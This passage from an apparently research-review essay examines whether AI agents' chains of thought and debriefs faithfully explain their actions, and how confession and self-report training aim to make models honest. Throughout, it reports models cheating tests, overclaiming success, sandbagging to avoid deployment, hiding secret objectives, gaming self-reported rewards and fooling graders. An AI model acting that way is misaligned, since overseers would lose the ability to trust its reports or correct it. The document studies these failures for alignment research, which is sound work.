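For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed in this direction and used this to predict the answer. The table gives the prediction's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Both columns are averages over the five models, calculated from the published figures.

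| Task | Gain in accuracy from writing a chain of thought | AUC before the chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Judging social behaviour | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Judging sentences about sport | +9.4 points | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.75 |

On tasks where writing out the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the reasoning began. The answer was much less predictable on logical deduction, where the written reasoning helped most, which suggests that the models worked out part of the answer as they wrote.

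Predicting a model's answer from its activations doesn't prove that the model has decided on it, because the activations may only reflect that a sentence sounds implausible. Cox and colleagues therefore *steered* the models by adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations as the models wrote. This changed the answers more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In one example, a model that had earlier answered a question about the footballer Lionel Messi correctly wrote that he was a basketball player, which supported the wrong answer. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Readers could catch this second kind of error by checking the logic, but they would have to check the facts to catch the first, because its conclusion does follow from the false claim.

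Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. They also acknowledge that in a reasoning model, they could sometimes predict the answer beforehand but could rarely change it.

A mistake in the reasoning text can change a model's answer even when the model barely needs that text to answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they inserted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

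The recalled run of the late-fee task is an extreme case of an answer settled in advance. It would be harder to detect this from activations here than in these experiments, because a code edit isn't a yes-or-no answer. Users of hosted models also can't see the activations.

### Changing a step in the agent's reasoning

Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, tested whether an agent's answer depends on its reasoning steps. An agent based on GPT-4o answered questions and wrote out its reasoning. A program then replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, and the agent continued from there. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored how similar the new answer $a^*$ was to the original answer $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is

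$$\phi = 1 - S(a, a^*).$$

If the answer stayed nearly the same despite the contradiction, Khanzadeh counted a violation.

| Type of question | Mean faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause climate change, but the agent's final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "Reasoning Theater" and concludes that the answers come from what the model learned in training.

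This conclusion goes too far, because the test can't distinguish an agent that ignores its reasoning from one that corrects it. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spotted the contradiction in a later step and went back to its original view. That counts as a violation, but a person who rejects a false premise about the climate is reasoning well.

The numbers are also unclear. The paper describes a dataset of 500 questions but reports an audit of 30 reasoning traces, with an overall violation rate of 76.7%. The rates in the table can't come from 30 traces with one verdict each, because 96% requires at least 23 traces and 92% requires at least another 12, for a total of at least 35. The experiment also altered only the first step, which later steps have the most opportunity to correct.

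A better test for agents would change something that the model can't know from memory. For example, the developer could change the payment in the test so that the dates really differ, leaving the agent no other source for the old value. If the agent still makes the same edit without investigating further, it has not used the dates. Changing only the agent's sentence "Both dates are 31 March" is a weaker test, because the agent can look at the printed dates and correct the sentence.

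### Reasons that fit the facts

Other researchers check whether an agent's stated reasons agree with facts that a program can calculate. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models playing poker. Before each action, the model explained its choice and recorded its main claims in a fixed format.

Poker suits this method because a program can often work out whether a reason makes sense. Suppose the pot holds 75 chips and a player must pay 25 to stay in the hand. The call breaks even if the player's chance of winning is

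$$\frac{25}{75 + 25} = 25\%.$$

A player who calls because "the odds are good" but has only a 10% chance of winning has given a reason that doesn't fit the game. The researchers used both a program with fixed rules and language models to audit the explanations, and classed each one as faithful, rationalised or uncertain.

Most explanations given before the first shared cards appeared counted as faithful. Once those cards appeared, the share of rationalised explanations rose sharply and stayed at a similar level for the rest of the hand. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

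However, their audit doesn't establish what drove the decisions. A player could miscalculate its chances, call because of the mistake, and report that reason truthfully, yet the audit would class the explanation as rationalised. Another player could choose out of habit and give a reason that happens to fit the odds. The players explained themselves before acting, so the results may not apply to accounts given afterwards. The auditors also agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.29 and 0.39 for the language models and the fixed rules.

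*TriEx* contains one causal test. The players kept scores for their opponents' traits, such as aggressiveness. When the researchers changed one score and replayed the decision, the action changed in about 26% of cases, mostly in the expected direction. This shows that the players used the scores, but not that they accurately reported how they used them.

A similar problem affects technical explanations. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune computer programs for speed and adjust the settings used to train neural networks. He counted an explanation as correct if the measurements changed as the explanation predicted.

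| Task | Actions that improved the result | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Tuning neural networks | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model claimed that its changes would speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which occur when the processor needs data that isn't in its fast memory. The program ran about 1% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. In a neural-network task, the model correctly diagnosed unstable training, but its fix made the result worse.

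The two tasks differ in many ways, so it's unclear why the pattern reversed. But they show that we can't judge an explanation by the model's success or failure alone. The model may also have chosen its changes because it expected fewer cache misses, in which case its account would be faithful about its reasons but wrong about the program.

### The outside reader

Nisbett and Wilson compared people's explanations of their own behavior with observers' explanations. Researchers can make the same comparison for an agent's debrief by having another model write a debrief from the same transcript. If the second debrief is as accurate, the agent's own adds no information about its processing.

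The agent's account and the outside reader's both need a test that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound. A developer could ask the agent and the outside reader to predict whether the late-fee fix would change if the dates differed, if the comment in `fees.py` were missing, or if the test had a different name. Rerunning the task with each change would show which of them predicted better.

To show privileged access, the comparison also has to be fair. If the outside reader is a much weaker model, the agent may do better because it is better at reading transcripts. If the agent still has reasoning that the outside reader can't see, it may do better because it has more text.

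Binder and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test. They trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained other models to predict the same behaviour. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models did. But Lindsey discusses a later argument that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and every model is most similar to itself. The later work found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect. On Lindsey's reading, a model has privileged access to its own learned concepts, but these results don't show that it is aware of its own processing.

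Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed their behaviour. The researchers already knew the answers from their experiments. After training on such questions, the models answered them about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw the same transcripts.

A test for privileged access used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, each trained on data about itself and on data about the other. In both cases, the outside model predicted as well as the model itself. Larger models might do better, and neither of these models wrote a chain of thought.

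The researchers also gave an outside reader three tools that describe a model's activations in words, but none improved the reader's predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. An agent with some access to its activations could face the same difficulty.

Other studies do find an advantage for the model itself. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation provides:

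$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has provided a third of the possible improvement. The measured values ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were useful. However, 5–15% of explanations led all the predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again hitting the men.

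Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The original explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. The advantage was smallest for Gemma 3, the only family without separate reasoning text to draw on.

This is weaker evidence for privileged access than it appears, because the other model happened to give the same answer but had not studied the first model's behaviour. Two doctors can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, and each will describe their own reasons better than the other's. A stronger test would compare the model with an outside reader who has the full transcript or has seen the model answer many similar questions.

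Two studies of models trained to explain themselves also found an advantage for self-explanation. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tested explanations of what a model's internal features represent and which parts of the model or the input affect its output. Models explained themselves more accurately than other models explained them, even when the other models were more capable.

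*Introspective Coupling* (2026) partly answers the objection about similarity. A model that had learned to explain behaviour explained its own current behaviour better than an external explainer trained to explain that model. The external explainer's explanations also matched the explainer's own behaviour better than that of the model it had learned to explain. This suggests that explanations can be tied to the particular model that gives them.

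These results don't show that an ordinary agent can explain a long task better than an outside reader can. The clearest advantages over outside readers come from models with special training and from questions about internal features or single answers. Until someone finds a similar advantage in debriefs, a developer should assume that another capable model given the same record would explain the task about as well.

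### What a model can report about its own processing

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with its computation. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined an approximate sum with features that work like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

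The account gives a correct method for adding the numbers, but it isn't the method the model used. An agent's debrief can have the same fault if it explains how an engineer would find the late-fee bug when the agent found it another way.

Lindsey tested whether models can detect a change to their internal state. He recorded the activation pattern for a concept, added it to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Nothing in the conversation revealed the concept, so the model couldn't have identified it from the text. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

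This is evidence that the model has some access to its internal states, but that access is unreliable and the situation is artificial. The model also had to report a state that was present when the question arrived, whereas in a debrief, it has to report the cause of something that happened many steps earlier, when its activations were different.

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested reports about reasons more directly. They trained models to choose between options such as flats or holidays, giving each feature a hidden weight. For example, a model might learn to value natural light twice as much as quiet. Because the researchers had set the weights, they could check what the models said about them. The models could report the weights they had learned, and further training made their reports more accurate. However, the weights were stable preferences that applied to many choices, whereas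 a debrief usually concerns the reason for one action.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Readers often try to confirm a debrief by comparing it with the agent's chain of thought. Whether this works depends on what the chain of thought can explain.

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning does not by itself explain its answer. A model carries out many computations at once, but its text presents a single sequence of steps. The text may leave out the factor that mattered most, such as a hint. It may also contain errors that the model corrects without saying so. For example, a model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 but use the correct value, 13, in the next step, so anyone following the written steps would not reach the model's answer.

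In a survey of 1,000 papers on chain of thought, 21.7% relied on it as an account of how the model works. A language model classified the papers, but people also checked papers in high-stakes fields such as medicine, where the share was 14 of 35.

The opposing argument is that some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results and reading them back, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. The text is then part of the computation, so it should contain information about how the model reached its answer. Emmons and colleagues (2025) defend a version of this view, and Baker and colleagues (2025) found that reading agents' chains of thought could reveal cheating.

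The experiments on settled answers and altered steps give this argument some support. Cox and colleagues found answers hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, and Khanzadeh found far fewer violations in mathematics than in general knowledge. In both studies, the reasoning text seemed to matter more when the model couldn't just recall the answer.

Even if a model does worse without its reasoning text, the content of that text may not be what helps. In some experiments, models solved more problems when they could write meaningless filler such as dots, possibly because each extra token allows more computation. Models trained on corrupted reasoning have also performed about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. To find out what the model used, a researcher therefore needs tests that change the content of the text as well as tests that remove it.

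The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring and may play a larger part in hard tasks, but they object to treating it as a full explanation without testing it. Their opponents mostly claim that it contains useful information, which can be true even if it leaves out important causes of the answer.

Neither argument makes a debrief a reliable account of causes. The agent writes the debrief after the edit, so the debrief can't have helped produce the edit, however hard the task was. At best, it accurately repeats reasoning that did. If Barez and colleagues are right, a debrief that matches the chain of thought may leave out the same causes that the chain of thought leaves out. If their opponents are right, a match is more valuable on hard tasks, but only if the agent still had its reasoning when it wrote the debrief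 or could reconstruct it from the log.

The late-fee bug is probably an easy task in this sense. A developer can check by giving a fresh session the failing test and the function, but no tools, and asking for the fix immediately. If the fresh session changes the comparison every time, the agent didn't need to print the dates, although it may still have used them. If the fresh session keeps failing, the agent probably depended on something it found during the run, and the developer can look for it in the log.

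## Training agents to give honest accounts

If graders that reward the appearance of success teach agents to overclaim, developers might get more honest accounts by changing what the graders reward. OpenAI and others have tried this since 2025, mostly by training models to admit when they failed or broke a rule.

### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

OpenAI's remedy for o3's false claims was to give the next model tasks it couldn't finish and reward it for admitting this. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes three kinds of task used to train GPT-5 Thinking, the successor to o3:

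- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network access
- tasks whose tools OpenAI had disabled or set to return errors
- requests that lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about

OpenAI then measured how often each model gave a deceptive response in similar situations.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
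| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

These tests closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that a model should decline to answer. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of them and o3 declined 44%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole improvement.

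This remedy did not stop later models from misleading users on other kinds of task. In OverclaimBench, every tool worked and no file was missing, but when the GPT-5.6 models left a review incomplete, their reports were usually misleading. A model could learn to admit that a tool failed without learning to admit that it stopped reading early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports that these models went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, although still rarely. They therefore had more to admit, though this finding concerns their actions rather than their reports.

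Some recent models reliably report when a task is impossible. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradiction in 238. Three other models cheated in 264 attempts and clearly explained the contradiction in only 72 (27%). A model that cheats can truthfully report that all tests pass, so a grader that checks only whether each statement is true would miss the problem. The experiment doesn't show what kind of training made the Claude models different.

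### How confessions work

An admission in the main answer can cost the model reward, because the grader also scores that answer for correctness and helpfulness. To avoid this conflict, OpenAI developed *confessions*, which put the admission in a separate output with its own reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model answers the user, and graders score the answer in the usual way.
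2. A system message asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists all the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, including unstated ones. It assesses whether the answer met each of them, then lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate grader scores the report on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.
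5. Training applies this score only to the report. The reward for the answer stays the same, whatever the model confesses.

A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn a second one for admitting it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes in its chain of thought that the exact counts are hard to guarantee. It then puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could persuade a careless grader that the counts are right. In its confession, it lists the word counts as an objective it did not meet.

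In the short run of the late-fee task, a confession about the debrief might read:

> I did not meet the objective of describing the work accurately. I said that I had printed both dates and run the whole test suite, but I ran only the late-fee test.

### What the tests on GPT-5 Thinking found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it in situations designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and other misbehaviour. On average, the rate of *false negatives* was 4.4%. OpenAI defines a false negative as a case in which the model misbehaved and did not confess, so

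$$P(\text{false negative}) = P(\text{misbehaved}) \times P(\text{no confession} \mid \text{misbehaved}).$$

The model may therefore have confessed to less than 95.6% of its misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, a rate of 4.4% would mean that it left 8.8% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. If it misbehaved in a fifth, it would have left 22% unconfessed.

Even in that second case, a confession report would be useful. If the model never confesses to something it didn't do, a report without a confession lowers the estimated probability that it misbehaved from 20% to about 5%.

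OpenAI found that when the model failed to confess, it was almost always confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept because the training used relatively little data and computation.

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its reports were mostly right even before training. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to miss an objective, and less likely to say that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had occurred.

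This improvement may come from more careful checking rather than greater honesty. A model that says it is unsure isn't necessarily lying, and the tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour in the answer, not false confessions. A clearer test of honesty would start with a model that lies when asked for a report.

Confessions got worse on one test, which measured *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly. The model had information that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat most of these as borderline cases, but the missing reason is important in a debrief.

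### Why honesty might earn the most reward

A model trained to confess might learn to deceive the confession grader too. Barak and colleagues accept that this grader can make mistakes, but they argue that honesty will still usually be the easiest way to earn reward from it.

Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheating solution has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more reward. In the confession, the model can either admit to cheating or deny it. Honesty earns more if

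$$P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{admits}) > P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{denies}).$$

If a false denial fools the grader half the time, an admission needs to convince it more than half the time. This should be easy, because the model can point to the line where it cheated. The grader then has to check only one claim, whereas to reject a denial it might have to search the whole answer for faults.

OpenAI tested this argument on the word-count task by using the same weak model to grade answers and confessions. Over time, the model being trained learned to fool the answer grader, which became worse at spotting wrong counts. Meanwhile, the confessions became more accurate, until the model being trained admitted nearly all of its failures.

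This supports the argument, but the task is a favourable test of it. A grader that can't reliably check the length of every sentence may still be able to confirm an admission that one sentence is too short. If a model had misread a long contract, its confession would be harder to grade, because the grader might need to understand the contract to recognise that the confession was honest.

The argument fails if the grader accepts denials at least as often as admissions, because the inequality would then favour a false denial. This could happen if the grader prefers reports that mention no problems, or if evidence of misbehaviour is hard to find.

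Rewarding honesty also fails if the model doesn't know what it did wrong. The reward doesn't give it that knowledge, so its report can be sincere but false. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from confusion, which suggests that this problem is common.

Training also risks teaching a model to be honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained a model on invented documents about what its grader rewarded. The model then had to promise not to use a restricted tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish a coding task. It broke the promise far more often if the documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, and by the end of this training it did so 87% of the time. The experiment tested promises rather than confessions, but a model could also expect no reward for honesty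 when it answers a developer's debrief question.

### Self-report fine-tuning

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, started with a model that lied under questioning. Their method, *self-report fine-tuning*, trains a model on short example conversations in which the model answers a factual question and the user asks whether the answer was true. Half the answers are wrong, but the model always replies honestly when asked about them.

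Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 770 of these conversations, which contained nothing about agents or secrets. They then tested it on four tasks that lasted 20 to 150 turns. The system prompt gave the model an objective and instructions to keep it confidential. In one task, the model had to book flights for visitors but secretly use only one airline, even though its flights were far more expensive.

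| | GPT-4.1 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a hidden objective by asking ($F_1$) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective obtained | 0% | 28–100%, depending on the task |
| Following the system prompt when the user contradicts it | 72% | 61% |

The model falsely admitted to a hidden objective in at most 1% of the cases where it had none. The training made the model more candid but did not significantly change how often it carried out the hidden objective. Models also differ in how much they disclose without this training. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details without it.

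The order of the questions also mattered. Li and colleagues got the most detail by starting with a multiple-choice question and moving gradually to open ones. Starting with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. The reverse order is best for an ordinary debrief, but this model had instructions to hide something, and an initial admission made further disclosure easier.

The training worked only under particular conditions. When the conversations supplied the wrong answers and the model learned only to admit them, questioning recovered no details on any task. Honesty also mostly failed to carry over when the admissions matched the true answer but contradicted what the model believed. Training a model to give a correct confession that it doesn't believe may therefore not make it more honest.

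The original method also had a serious side effect, teaching the model to give false answers as well as to admit them. In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested the method on factual questions that GPT-4.1 normally gets right, and the trained model got 43% of them wrong. When they trained on the model's own natural mistakes instead, the error rate on a similar test was 11%, close to the 9% they measured for the untrained model.

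However, the safer version was much less effective. In one test, the model had instructions to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. After the safer training, it admitted wrong answers only 5 percentage points more often than it falsely disowned right ones. With the original method, which included invented wrong answers in the training data, the difference was 48 points. Chaurasia and colleagues could not explain the gap between the two versions and consider the original method suitable only for auditing.

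One way to avoid the side effect is to keep the honest reporter separate from the working agent. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights. The adapter is switched off while the model does its main task, so training it can't change how the model does that task.

In a simpler version, Li and colleagues had the trained model answer questions about transcripts from ordinary GPT-4.1. It detected hidden objectives almost as well as in its own runs, but recovered fewer details. This suggests that much of the detection came from rereading the transcript, since every hidden objective was in the system prompt. The trained model also disclosed the objective whether or not it had achieved it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue an objective acquired in training without being able to describe it.

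### The same training can produce different reporters

Even if a model learns to admit failure, later training can change this behavior. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to reach a target number by combining four other numbers. At first, the model admitted many of its failures. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for correct answers.

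Across 20 repeats of this training, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. In another test, Feng and colleagues saved a half-trained model and continued its training ten separate times from that point, changing only the random choices. The ten resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

Small changes to the text also affected whether the models admitted failure. They usually put a paragraph break before an admission, and inserting that break made them admit failure more often. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make their reporting more consistent. A report that omits a failure therefore doesn't show that the model was unaware of the failure or that it was hiding it.

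Rewarding admissions directly can help, but only while the model still sometimes makes them, because training can't reward an admission that never appears.

Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In a larger Qwen model, this cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent endings from 21% to 2%.

These were small models on controlled tasks, and some other model families varied less. Still, a developer who has measured how often one version of an agent admits failure should measure it again after an update, even if coding scores are unchanged.

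### If graders reward the signs themselves

Suppose a developer decides that good debriefs contain specific details, dead ends, surprise and self-criticism, and trains an agent with a grader that rewards them. The agent will learn to write them whether or not the events occurred. If it eventually mentions a dead end after every run, the likelihood ratio of a mentioned dead end is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{100\%}{100\%} = 1.$$

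The accounts would look more convincing than before, but the dead ends in them would tell a reader nothing.

No study appears to have rewarded these signs directly, but one task in *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) rewarded a model based on its own report. The model had to repair something and report on the result. During training, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the repairs got worse.

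Checking the log would make invention less profitable. Suppose the grader gives one point for a dead end and subtracts $c$ points if it catches an invented one, which it does with probability $p$. Inventing a dead end pays on average if

$$(1-p) - pc > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

A one-point penalty removes the agent's incentive to invent claims only if the grader catches at least half of them. With a nine-point penalty, the grader has to catch only a tenth. But no penalty works for a claim that the grader can never check, such as one about an unrecorded feeling of surprise.

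An agent could also create a real dead end just to report it. In the late-fee task, it could print both dates without needing them, then say it had suspected the time zone and ruled it out. The log would match this account. Training is most likely to teach this behavior if the reward for the account also applies to the work. Confessions reduce the risk by applying that reward only to the account, though the same model also does the work.

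Confessions partly share the problem, because their grader also rewards coverage of uncertainties. A model could learn to list doubts that never affected its work. To avoid this, a grader has to score a true statement of "I had no serious doubts" as highly as a list of doubts, but the transcript may not show whether the statement is true.

### Admitting a broken rule and explaining a result

Confessions compare an answer with the instructions it should have followed. A perfectly honest confession can therefore leave out how the agent reached its result. Suppose a developer asked for a confession about the debrief in each of the three late-fee runs, and the agent answered accurately:

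| Run | Honest confession | What it would show about the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | The fix works, and the description of the work is accurate. | Nothing about whether the dates mattered |
| Short | The debrief describes checks that did not take place. | The time-zone check played no part |
| Recalled | The fix works, and the description of the calls is accurate. | Nothing about the remembered fix |

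The agent in the recalled run broke no instruction by using a remembered fix, so it has no violation to confess there. The time-zone explanation is false, but the agent may not know that.

Barak and colleagues ran the closest test of confessions as explanations. They used tasks in which a hint or bias might influence the model, and asked a second model to detect the influence. The second model often did worse when it read the confession than when it read the chain of thought, although the confession helped in some cases. They say this is unsurprising, because confessions are meant to reveal wrongdoing and using a hint isn't necessarily wrong. They also note that a model may answer the questions in the confession report honestly but never mention something nobody thought to ask about.

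They suggest that a confessing model could have an advantage over an outside reader because it can draw on the internal processing behind its answer. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own transcripts than about other models'.

Training a model to explain its results honestly would require a grader that knows what caused them. Finding the cause takes reruns like those Karvonen and colleagues used, which a grader that reads only the transcript doesn't have. In the recalled run, the time-zone explanation fits every entry in the log, so such a grader would probably mark it as honest even though it is false. Training would then make the agent more likely to give explanations like it.
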